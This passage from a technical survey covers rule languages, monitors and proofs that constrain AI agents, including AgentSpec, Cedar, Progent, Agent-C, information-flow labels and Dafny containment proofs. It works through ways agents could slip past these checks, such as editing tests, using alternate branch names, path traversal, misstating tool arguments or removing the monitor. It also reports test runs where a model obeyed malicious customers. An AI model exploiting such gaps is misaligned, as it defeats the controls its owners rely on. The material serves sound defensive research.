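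Checking the rules added little time. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds. Evaluating the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.8 seconds on average. These figures exclude time spent waiting for a person to answer or for a model to re-examine its plan.

In all three tests, the researchers knew the dangers when they wrote the rules. The programming test also contained only risky instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the rules raise false alarms in ordinary work. None of the tests involves an agent that changes itself. Such an agent could acquire tools that have no trigger, or learn to write code that the Python functions do not recognise. If it can edit the harness, it could also remove the monitor, because AgentSpec intercepts a function in the agent's main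 loop.

### Cedar

*Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), from Amazon's cloud computing company AWS, presents Cedar as a general language for permissions in applications. AWS did not make Cedar for agents, but later built it into Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its service for running agents. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview in December, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release the following March.

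In this product, a gateway outside the agent's code checks every call from the agent to its tools that passes through the gateway. It cannot check commands that the agent runs on its own machine.

AWS calls each Cedar rule a "policy". A rule has an effect, which is either "permit" or "forbid", and a scope made up of three parts:

1. The principal is the user or other entity that makes the request.
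2. The action is the operation, which in AgentCore is a call to a particular tool.
3. The resource is what the request is aimed at, which in AgentCore is the gateway.

A rule can also have conditions, introduced by "when" or "unless", and these can refer to the arguments of the tool call.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent may apply a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity and product types come from the tool call, which the model fills in. Cedar can therefore guarantee that no discount goes through when the stated quantity is below 50, but not that the stated quantity is correct.

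The same problem affects another of AWS's examples, a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Cedar takes the current time from the system but the order date from the agent's tool call. If the agent gives a wrong date, either by mistake or because it has learned that refunds please customers, the refund will go through unless the refund tool looks up the order itself. A specification writer therefore has to check who supplied each value in a rule.

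Cedar combines the rules in a simple way. A request *r* is allowed if and only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does:

*allowed(r)* ⟺ (some permit rule matches *r*) ∧ (no forbid rule matches *r*)

A request that matches no rule fails the first half of the formula, so Cedar denies it by default. The second half gives forbid rules priority over permit rules. The order of the rules makes no difference. A new forbid rule can only reduce what the agent may do, and a new permit rule can only extend it. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so evaluation always ends, and a program can analyse a whole set of rules before the agent runs.

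### Three requests from the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent in the running example may edit files and run tests, and may never push to the main branch. (To push is to send recorded changes to the shared copy of the code, and the main branch is the version that everyone relies on.) In the style of Cedar, with shortened names, the specification could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder",
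  action in [Action::"edit_file", Action::"run_tests"],
  resource == Repository::"shop"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"push",
  resource
)
when { context.input.branch == "main" };
```

In the second rule, "principal" and "resource" stand alone, so the rule applies to everyone and every repository. The table shows what happens to three requests from the agent concerning the repository "shop".

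| Request | Does a permit rule match? | Does a forbid rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| run_tests | Yes | No | Allow |
| push, with branch "main" | No | Yes | Deny |
| install_package | No | No | Deny |

The agent can't install a package, even though no rule forbids it. If the agent wrote a new tool and registered it with the gateway, the gateway would also reject calls to that tool until someone wrote a permit rule for it.

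The second request would fail even without the forbid rule, since no permit rule covers pushing. The forbid rule becomes useful when the owner later decides to let the agent push its work and a colleague adds a permit rule for "push". Pushes to other branches then succeed, but pushes to "main" still fail, even if the colleague never read the forbid rule.

However, the condition compares text, and in the version-control program Git, "refs/heads/main" is another name for the main branch. If the push tool passes its argument to Git unchanged, a request to push to that name matches the new permit rule but not the forbid rule, so the push goes through. A narrower rule that permits pushes only when the branch is exactly "agent-work" would be safer, because default deny would then block any other spelling.

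The first rule has a less obvious gap. The agent may edit files, including the tests, so it could edit a test to make it push to the main branch and then ask to run the tests. Cedar would correctly allow both requests, and the push would succeed if the machine that runs the tests holds the password for the shared repository. The rule is safe only if "run_tests" does nothing except run tests, but the agent's permission to edit files lets it change what "run_tests" does.

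AgentCore also uses the rules to decide which tools the agent sees. When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would deny whatever the arguments. With the two rules above, neither "push" nor "install_package" would appear. The shorter list mainly saves the agent from wasted attempts, since the gateway would deny calls to the hidden tools anyway. AWS says it removes a whole class of risk, because a model cannot try to use a tool it does not know exists, but a model might guess a tool's name or find it in notes made before the rules changed.

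AWS argues for Cedar with worked examples but reports no experiment like the one on AgentSpec, so there is no comparable figure for how many harmful actions a typical set of Cedar rules would stop.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against prompt injection whose rules resemble Cedar's but do not specify who is making the request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". In one example, the agent may send Slack messages only to "alice" and may read emails only by requesting the 20 most recent.

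For each call, the monitor checks the rules about that tool, forbid rules before allow rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. The conditions are written in the language itself, so unlike with AgentSpec, there are no Python functions to read. However, a condition like "is a family member" can only be written as a list of names.

Unlike Cedar, Progent specifies what should happen after a refusal. The monitor can end the run, ask the user, or, by default, return a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to try something else. These messages help an honest agent finish its task, but each one also gives an agent that learns from experience more information about where the limits are.

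An organisation can place a fixed set of rules above the rules for a particular task. In Shi and colleagues' algorithm, the monitor checks the fixed rules first and uses the task's rules only if no fixed rule applies. A call that the fixed rules forbid stays forbidden, but the task's rules may still allow a call that the fixed rules do not mention. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' statement that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules allow. Anyone who wants a firm limit therefore has to write it as an explicit prohibition in the fixed rules.

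The paper's main results come from rules that a model wrote. Shi and colleagues also tried hand-written rules on ASB, a collection of prompt injection attacks, and report that the hand-written rules reduced successful attacks to zero. Unlike the model, the people who wrote these rules knew which tools to trust. Many attack tools had names and descriptions so similar to those of legitimate tools that the researchers think a person without this knowledge would also struggle to tell them apart.

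Progent does not stop harmful text in the agent's answers or attacks that use only calls the task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products. An outside assessment in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, which are error-prone to write by hand. The same is true of Cedar and AgentSpec.

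### What a rule about one call cannot express

The running example's original rule allows a commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit. Plain Cedar cannot express this rule because, as AWS's *Temporal policies* explains, standard Cedar rules are stateless and depend only on the current request. A request to commit looks the same whether the tests passed a minute ago or have never run, so the owner can only allow all commits or none. Any requirement about order has this problem, including the common one that a person must approve an action first.

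For the same reason, Cedar rules can't limit the total across several actions. One of AWS's example rules lets an agent process refunds of less than $500. Under that rule, Cedar would allow a hundred refunds of $499 each, although they add up to $49,900.

These rules also cannot take account of where data came from. The arguments of a request to send an email include the recipient and the text, but they don't show whether the text summarizes a confidential report the agent has just read. A rule that looks for particular words would miss a paraphrase. Forbidding all email to outsiders would be sound but not complete, since it would also stop the agent from answering customers.

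The software around the monitor can supply some of the missing history. In Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, a walkthrough for developers, the software that calls Cedar adds the number of calls so far to each request, so that a rule can set a limit. It could also add a note that the tests have passed. But the ordinary code that keeps the count and the note must then be correct, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base. AgentSpec's Python functions can read the whole trace, but they also become part of that base. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026, moves this bookkeeping into the language, so that a rule can refer directly to what the agent did earlier in a session.

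## How can a specification cover the order of actions and the flow of data?

A monitor can apply the running example's commit rule without storing the whole trace. It only needs to record whether the tests have passed since the last edit, which is a single yes-or-no value.

### The commit rule as an automaton

An automaton is a machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them as events arrive. The automaton for the commit rule has two states, "untested" and "tested", and starts in "untested". The table shows how it responds to each event.

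| State | Edit | Passing test run | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Stay in untested | Move to tested | Block |
| Tested | Move to untested | Stay in tested | Allow, and stay in tested |

Suppose the agent edits a file and runs the tests. When they pass, the automaton moves to "tested", so the monitor allows the agent to commit. The agent then corrects a comment in the same file and asks to commit again. This edit has moved the automaton back to "untested", so the monitor blocks the commit until the agent runs the tests again and they pass. Correcting a comment is unlikely to break anything, but the rule makes no exception for comments.

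Drawing up the table raises the question of what should happen if the tests pass and then fail on the same code, as unreliable tests sometimes do. Taken literally, the English rule still allows a commit, because the tests have passed since the last edit. An owner who wants to block the commit can add a column in which a failing run leads to "untested". The automaton depends on the monitor to recognise each event. If the agent changes a file through a shell command that the monitor doesn't count as an edit, the state stays at "tested".

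*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) introduced machines of this kind, now called security automata, to specify what a monitor should enforce. The paper's own example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. This automaton also has two states, but it cannot return to the first, so a single read blocks all later messages. A security automaton may have infinitely many states, so it could keep a running total and stop the previous section's agent from paying out a hundred refunds of $499 each.

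### The same rule in temporal logic

In temporal logic, the commit rule takes one line:

G (commit → (¬edit S pass))

- G means "always". What follows it must hold at every position in the trace.
- The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".
- S means "since". The formula *a* S *b* holds at a position if *b* held there or earlier, and *a* has held at every position after that.

The whole formula therefore requires that, whenever the agent commits, there is an earlier passing test run with no edit after it.

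Some versions of the logic have only operators that look forward. The rule then becomes:

(¬commit W pass) ∧ G (edit → (¬commit W pass))

W is "weak until", so ¬commit W pass means that no commit happens until a test run passes, and none ever happens if no run passes. The symbol ∧ means "and". The first half covers the start of the trace, and the second half covers the time after each edit. Both formulas allow the same traces, and software can translate either into the automaton above.

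Dantas and colleagues interpret such formulas over finite traces, because an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions. This matters for rules that use the operator F, "eventually", such as G (edit → F pass), which means "every edit is eventually followed by a passing test run". A monitor could check an endless trace forever without finding a violation, whereas a finite trace breaks the rule if it ends before the tests pass. The monitor can detect this violation only when the trace ends.

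### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce safety properties and nothing else. The monitor observes a single run, so the requirement must be one that each run meets or breaks regardless of other runs. The monitor must also halt a run as soon as it becomes unacceptable, even if a later step could correct it, because the program might stop before taking that step. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps. Every forbidden run therefore has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

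The commit rule passes this test. As Basin (2012) points out, so do history-based access rules in general. "Answer every customer eventually" fails it.

Schneider notes that such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Answer every customer within an hour" is a safety property because a violation is final once the hour is up, but halting the agent doesn't produce an answer.

The theorem implies that several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together, so an owner can split a complicated specification into parts. It also implies that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, but it then blocks some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, it blocks everything and never allows a violation.

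### Monitors that insert or suppress actions

Monitors for agents usually do more than halt the agent. Progent, for example, can refuse a single call and let the agent try something else. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. The paper models such monitors as edit automata. The monitor must always produce a run that obeys the rule, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule.

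Suppose the coding agent may start a temporary server but must eventually shut it down. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this rule. Every run that uses the server leaves the rule unmet until the server is shut down, so halting the agent when the server starts would also block acceptable runs. An edit automaton can hold back the request to start the server until the agent also asks to shut it down, then release both requests, so that the server never starts without also being shut down.

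This solves the problem in theory, but the agent presumably needed to use the server in between. Ligatti and colleagues model a program's intended actions as a fixed sequence that continues regardless of what the monitor does with each action. An AI agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so withholding a request will often leave the agent stuck.

Inserting actions is more practical. If the agent tries to commit before running the tests, the monitor could run them itself and allow the commit if they pass. It could also shut down any server the agent left running when the task ends. The owner then has to trust the monitor's actions as well as its decisions, which enlarges the trusted computing base.

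### Agent-C

Agent-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the model is still generating a call. Its language has five basic statements. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls in a given order. "Forall" restricts every call to a tool, and "Exists" requires at least one. Their conditions can refer to arguments, to results of earlier calls, and to data stored behind the tools, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply.

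One rule covers a shop's customer service agent. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have used an email address to find the customer's ID, and that ID must belong to the owner of the order. The rule combines a requirement about the sequence of actions with a check on stored data, which the trace might not contain.

The commit rule is harder to express than it looks. "Before" can require a passing test run at some earlier time, but each statement relates at most two calls, so none can require that no edit came between them. One way round this is to compare versions of the code. In the style of Agent-C:

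```
before(
  commit(repo=r), True,
  t:run_tests(repo=.*),
  output(t) == state(code_version(r))
)
```

Here "run_tests" returns a fingerprint of the code after a successful run, and "code_version" returns the fingerprint of the current code. Neither fingerprint comes from the model. "True" means the rule applies to every commit. If the agent has edited anything since the tests passed, the fingerprints differ and no earlier test run satisfies the condition. This version also catches edits the monitor failed to recognise.

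Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A "Before" rule about a call *P* and a required earlier call *P′* becomes:

∀*t*. (the call at time *t* is *P*, and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*. (the call at time *t′* is *P′*, and φ₂ holds)

In the commit rule, *P* is the commit, *P′* is the test run, φ₁ is "True" and φ₂ is the comparison of fingerprints.

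Once the model has produced a tool's name and arguments, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace. It then passes the trace and the specification to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over data such as numbers and strings can be made true. The solver checks whether at least one continuation of the trace could still satisfy the specification. If so, Agent-C allows the call; otherwise, it discards the call. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the specification would be too strict, because the agent might misbehave later after almost any call.

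After a rejection, Agent-C can take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) back to the point where it began the tool's name and make it choose again. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C has to request a new call from the start. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model can read before its next attempt.

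### The tests of Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and each company has a written policy. They translated the policies into Agent-C rules and added, for each company, 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as details of another person's order.

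The table shows results on the ordinary tasks for three of the five models. Conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, was 100 percent with Agent-C in every case. Task success counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
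| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The weaker model gained most. Even with Agent-C, though, every model failed more than half of the airline tasks.

The paper's abstract gives lower starting figures for conformance, 77.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 percent for GPT-5. These match the averages over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 23.5 percent of the adversarial shop tasks and did what the malicious customer wanted in five of the 17 (29.4 percent). Once, it tried to send a refund to a different account from the one that had paid, which its instructions forbade. With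 Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful tasks.

AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B reached 84.1 percent conformance on the shop tasks and 79.3 percent on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules too, so these figures partly reflect how well they translated the policies into a competing system's language. With this model, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7 percent compared with 35.8 percent.

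The checks took time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B lasted 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without any monitor.

The 100 percent score is less surprising than it sounds, because Agent-C blocks every call that would break the rules, and the score measures whether any call broke the policies those rules encode. The result shows that the software works as designed and that no prohibited call got through, but not that the rules capture everything the company wants. It also doesn't cover what the agent writes to the customer.

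They also depend on the trace being accurate. Some policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", which records in the trace that the customer has agreed. If the model calls it without asking the customer, the rule is still satisfied.

Agent-C's formal guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end normally. If the model tries to finish without making the second call that an "After" rule requires, such as closing a file it opened, Agent-C ends the run with an error and the file stays open. This limit is consistent with Schneider's result, since a monitor can prevent a call but can't make the model produce one.

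The guarantee also holds only if the set of tools is fixed. Like AgentSpec, Agent-C does not deny calls by default, so it would allow calls to a new tool that no rule mentions.

### When harmless steps add up to harm

An agent with permission to read a customer database and send email can leak the database. Each permission is reasonable by itself, because the agent needs the database to answer questions and email to send the answers. Kaptein and colleagues use this case to argue that rules should apply to the agent's whole path, their word for the trace. Checking only the read or only the email would not reveal the leak.

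In this framework, ordinary access control is a special case in which the rule ignores the path and considers only who is acting and the kind of action. A rule that considers the path can allow outside email until the agent reads confidential data and forbid it afterward.

Evaluating the full path at every step would be slow on long tasks, so Kaptein and colleagues keep a short summary of the path for each task. The summary records, for example, the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. The monitor updates these values after each step and applies the rules to them. The two-state automaton for commits works the same way, with a one-bit summary.

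A summary of the path can leave out too much. One example rule blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, the rule lets an approval for one harmless email cover every later email in the same task. The commit rule avoids this because each edit cancels the earlier test run. An approval rule needs a similar limit, such as making each approval valid for only one message.

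Another of their rules uses the recorded sensitivity to score any attempt to send data outside. The score, one of the framework's estimates of how likely a violation is, equals the highest sensitivity so far divided by the top of the scale. If the agent has read a document at level 3 of 4, every later external message scores 0.75, even if it is unrelated to that document. The rule responds to the order of events because it has no information about where the message's content came from.

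### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes labels for both data and tools. Data might be labelled "private", and a tool that sends data outside might be labelled "external write". A monitor can then block any flow of private data into such a tool, without a separate rule for each pair of tools.

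Suppose the coding agent's project includes a secrets file with the password to a database, and the specification forbids secret data from reaching the network. The agent opens the file to find out why the program can't connect. The password now has the label "secret". The harness adds the file's contents to the prompt. Everything the model writes from then on may depend on them, so the monitor has to treat that output as secret too.

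If a planted instruction then makes the agent try to post the password on a public site, the monitor blocks the request. It would also block the request if the agent had encoded the password or split it into pieces, because the rule depends on where the data came from, not on what the text looks like.

Next, the agent tries to download the manual for the database software. The request contains nothing from the secrets file, but the monitor blocks it too, because the label has spread to everything the model writes. This over-blocking is the main drawback of labels. Reading one labeled file early on can cut the agent off from the network for the rest of the task.

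Schneider's paper explains why more careful checking by the monitor can't avoid the problem. Whether a request reveals the password depends on what the agent would have sent if the password had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that actually happened. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents every leak, but that rule will also block some requests that leak nothing.

Doshi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a calendar agent that lists a user's events, reschedules those that clash, and emails the people affected. The user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

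Their most cautious option is for a monitor to block all email after the agent has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this would block almost every email it is meant to send. It would also contradict another of their rules, which requires the agent to notify all attendees after each change. After listing events and moving a meeting, the agent would have to send an email that the monitor would block.

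One way to limit the spread of labels is for the harness to give the model a placeholder instead of the password and insert the real value only when an approved tool needs it. The model never receives the password, so its later output stays free of the label. This works for a password because the agent has to use it but not understand it, but it doesn't work for the calendar, which the agent has to read in order to reschedule meetings.

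Other systems pass a label on only when the labelled data seems to have influenced the output. This blocks less, but Doshi and colleagues consider such inferences unreliable, and a wrong one can let data leak. They recommend that a monitor ask the user to approve ambiguous flows, but warn that people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. User approval can therefore become less reliable when a monitor flags too many harmless flows.

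Someone also has to supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues want MCP servers to declare them for their tools and data, which would save work but require trusting whoever wrote the declarations. They checked a small formal model of the calendar agent and found that it could still reschedule an event and email the participants without leaking private data. They had not yet built a monitor for real agents, so this result shows that useful runs remain possible but not how many the labels would block in practice.

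Labels can also get lost. If the agent runs a script that copies the password into a new file, a monitor that observes only tool calls may treat the copy as ordinary data unless the operating system's kernel also tracks the label.

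## What can be proved before the agent runs?

The monitors described so far judge each action when the agent requests it, so an owner may discover a mistake in the rules only after the agent has done damage or got stuck. Proofs can reveal some mistakes earlier. A proof covers every case in a mathematical model, not just the cases someone has tested. An owner can prove something about the specification, a plan the agent has written, or the software that enforces the rules, but none of these proofs can replace the others.

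### Proofs about the specification

A program can translate a set of Cedar rules into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the rules allow. An SMT solver then looks for an allowed request with some unwanted feature. If it finds one, the owner has a concrete example of the problem. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, including those no agent has made.

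AWS offers this as Cedar Analysis. In one of its examples, a rule permits a refund if the customer's tier is "Gold" and the customer's tier is "Platinum". The writer meant "or". No request can satisfy both conditions, so the rule never permits anything. Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so it permits the discount for every quantity.

Some errors appear only when rules are combined. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Forbid rules take priority in Cedar, so the first rule has no effect. When an owner attaches rules to an AgentCore gateway, the service analyses the whole set and rejects it with an explanation if it finds such errors.

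The solver can also compare two specifications. Let *old(r)* mean that the old specification allows request *r*, and *new(r)* that the new one does. The new specification allows nothing extra exactly when no request satisfies

*new(r)* ∧ ¬*old(r)*

Suppose the coding agent may push only when the branch is exactly "agent-work". A colleague finds this too narrow and writes a rule that permits every push unless the branch is "main". If *b* is the branch, the formula becomes:

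*b* ≠ "main" ∧ *b* ≠ "agent-work"

The solver might return "release", which proves that the new rule allows more. Swapping old and new gives *b* = "agent-work" ∧ *b* = "main", which has no solution, so the new rule still allows everything the old one did.

But "refs/heads/main", Git's other name for the main branch, is also a solution. A colleague who sees only "release" may accept the change without noticing that the agent can now push to main.

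In AWS's own example of a comparison, a change that looks stricter is actually looser. The old rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. The new rule makes the exception apply only if the order also exceeds 200 items. With *q* for the quantity and *L* for "includes limited-edition products", the two rules are:

- old: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*
- new: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

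The requests that only the new rule allows are those with *L* ∧ 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200, such as an order for 73 limited-edition items. Cedar Analysis reports the new set as "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the change did not affect.

An owner who often revises the rules for a changing agent could use such comparisons to decide which revisions need careful review. However, the comparisons don't detect changes to what a tool does if its name stays the same. If the agent edits what "run_tests" does and the rules stay the same, the solver will correctly report that the old and new specifications are equivalent.

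### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies this kind of analysis to rules for agents. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Greenlight checks the rules for conflicts and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, and both are outside the harness.

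AWS makes strong claims for the service. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule". He argued that an error rate of 0.1 percent per step leaves about a 35 percent chance of success over 1,000 steps, though the figure is nearer 37 percent if errors are independent. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that, according to AWS, customers need to test each rule only once.

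Another AWS representative, Bice, was more careful, saying that a proof covers only the rules and system the customer has specified and modelled, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. If Greenlight finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path as a counterexample. If it finds none, the customer still has to establish that the tools behave as the model assumes and that the rules prevent the right things. Ordinary testing can help with both.

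Customers can also give Greenlight records of the agent's recent activity, which Greenlight uses to propose new rules for people to approve. This could be a weakness if the agent modifies itself. If the agent has picked up a bad habit, the records will contain it, and a proposed rule might permit it as normal work.

### Code that brings its own proof

Even a faultless specification doesn't tell the owner whether the agent's next program will obey it. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula dealt with a computer that receives a program from someone its owner does not trust. It works as follows:

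1. The owner publishes a safety requirement, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author writes a formal proof that the program meets the requirement, and sends the program and the proof together.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program which formula must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker goes through the proof step by step. The program runs only if the proof establishes that formula.

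Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the owner doesn't have to trust the author or even the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe. The trusted computing base consists of the checker, the part that derives the formula, and the logic they use.

An agent that writes scripts can be treated as an untrusted author. If every script must come with a proof that it is safe, it doesn't matter how the agent has changed since it wrote the last script.

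Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) applies this idea to agents' plans. The agent writes its whole plan in a restricted format before it calls any tools, using names in place of data it does not have yet. For "fetch and summarize my emails", the plan might fetch the emails, store them as "emails_fetched", pass that to a summarising tool, and return the result. Because the agent fixes the steps before it opens any email, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step.

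A malicious tool description or the user's own request could still influence the plan. Meijer therefore proposes that a program check the plan before anything runs. One of his rules forbids data from fetched emails from flowing into the body of an email to an outside address. A program that analyses source code can check every path through the plan for such a flow. A monitor would detect the forbidden email only when the agent tried to send it, after earlier steps had taken effect.

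This could work for the commit rule too. Suppose the coding agent plans to edit a file, run the tests, and then commit if they pass or report the failure if they don't. The checker cannot determine whether the tests will pass, but it can prove that every path to the commit includes a passing test run after the edit.

Meijer's example of deleting files shows how much depends on the requirement. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The delete tool accepts patterns, and the agent's plan is to delete "*.txt", which removes every text file. Suppose the requirement on the plan is:

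foo.txt ∉ *after* ∧ bar.txt ∉ *after*

where *after* is the set of files that exist when the plan has finished. The plan satisfies this requirement, because both files are gone. What is missing is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. With *before* for the files that existed at the start, it is:

for every other file *f*: *f* ∈ *after* ⟺ *f* ∈ *before*

Now the checker rejects the plan because it can't prove that the other text files survive. Meijer writes the frame condition only into the delete tool's contract, and says this is enough to make the check fail. But the requirement on the whole plan needs a frame condition too. Without it, the checker could determine exactly which files "*.txt" leaves alone, but losing the others would not violate the requirement.

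Meijer describes the agent as producing the proof itself, as Necula's untrusted author does. In Meijer's examples, though, the owner's analysis tools do the proving, and some of these are large programs that the owner has to trust. He acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how writing a plan in advance affects an agent's performance, although he expects it to help. Planning in advance seems likely to work better for a routine email request than for finding a bug, where the agent has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. Meijer expects that a monitor will still have to make some checks while the plan runs. Soteria, a later system, also verifies plans before agents carry them out.

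A proof about a plan also depends on each tool obeying its contract. If the agent has rewritten the delete tool since someone last checked it, a plan with a valid proof can still delete the wrong files.

### A proof about the enforcing software

The argument that a monitor's guarantee survives changes to the agent assumed that the monitor works correctly. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, set out to prove that it does for PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework for building agents. As far as they know, nobody had published such a proof for an agent framework. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers write code together with statements about what it must do, and a program tries to prove that the code satisfies them.

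Their model leaves out everything about the AI except the actions it requests. In Dafny, the AI is a procedure with no body that returns some value of the type "Action". Since the verifier has no information about how the procedure chooses, it must prove the rules for every value the procedure could return, at every step. Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow enforces three rules:

- The agent may read a file only if its path is under a given workspace folder.
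- It may call a tool only if the tool is on a list.
- It may not take more than a set number of steps.

The proof compares two state machines. The abstract machine contains little beyond what the rules mention, namely the paths read so far, the tools called and the number of steps. The concrete machine follows the loop in which PocketFlow receives an action and carries it out. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three things are true:

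1. Their starting states correspond.
2. Whenever the two are in corresponding states and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action, and this step has a corresponding effect and leads to a corresponding state.
3. If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the concrete step.

Each step of the concrete machine matches a step of the abstract machine, so every run of the concrete machine has a matching run of the abstract one. Dafny separately proves that the abstract machine obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions, so the concrete machine obeys them too. If the agent asks to read a forbidden file, the step has no effect in either machine.

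Moon and Varshney call the guarantee independent of the model's capability and alignment. A more capable or more malicious model can only choose a different sequence of actions, and the proof already covers every possible sequence. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds if the agent's memory, instructions or weights change, but not if PocketFlow changes.

### Outside the typed boundary

The theorem covers only effects that pass through the typed actions. Moon and Varshney call the condition that all effects do so effect exclusivity, and it amounts to complete mediation. If the agent can run Python directly or reach the network some other way, the proof doesn't apply to what it does there. Giving the agent a general shell tool is almost as limiting, because the proof then guarantees only that the agent used a permitted tool.

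The proof also leaves out the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The owner has to trust the Dafny compiler, which generates the Python code that runs, and the code that turns the model's text into typed actions. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, but sandboxes have flaws too. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gave ordinary programs full control of a machine and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A more capable model would presumably be better at finding such flaws, so the theorem's assumptions may be less likely to hold in practice for that model, even though the theorem itself does not depend on capability.

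The rule about files may also have a gap. The theorem printed in the paper requires each recorded path to start with the workspace folder. If this is a simple text comparison, it also accepts "/work/../secrets.txt" when the workspace is "/work". On most systems, ".." means the parent folder, so this path leads outside the workspace. Another part of the system would have to resolve the path before the check.

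Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specification, the machines and the proofs. A model that can see the code might restate the code's behavior as the requirement, so they hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. To test whether this mattered, they ran the process on two small agents with and without access to the code, four runs in all. Each result had to pass three automatic checks, including one that introduces a plausible mistake and confirms that the proof then fails. Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent.

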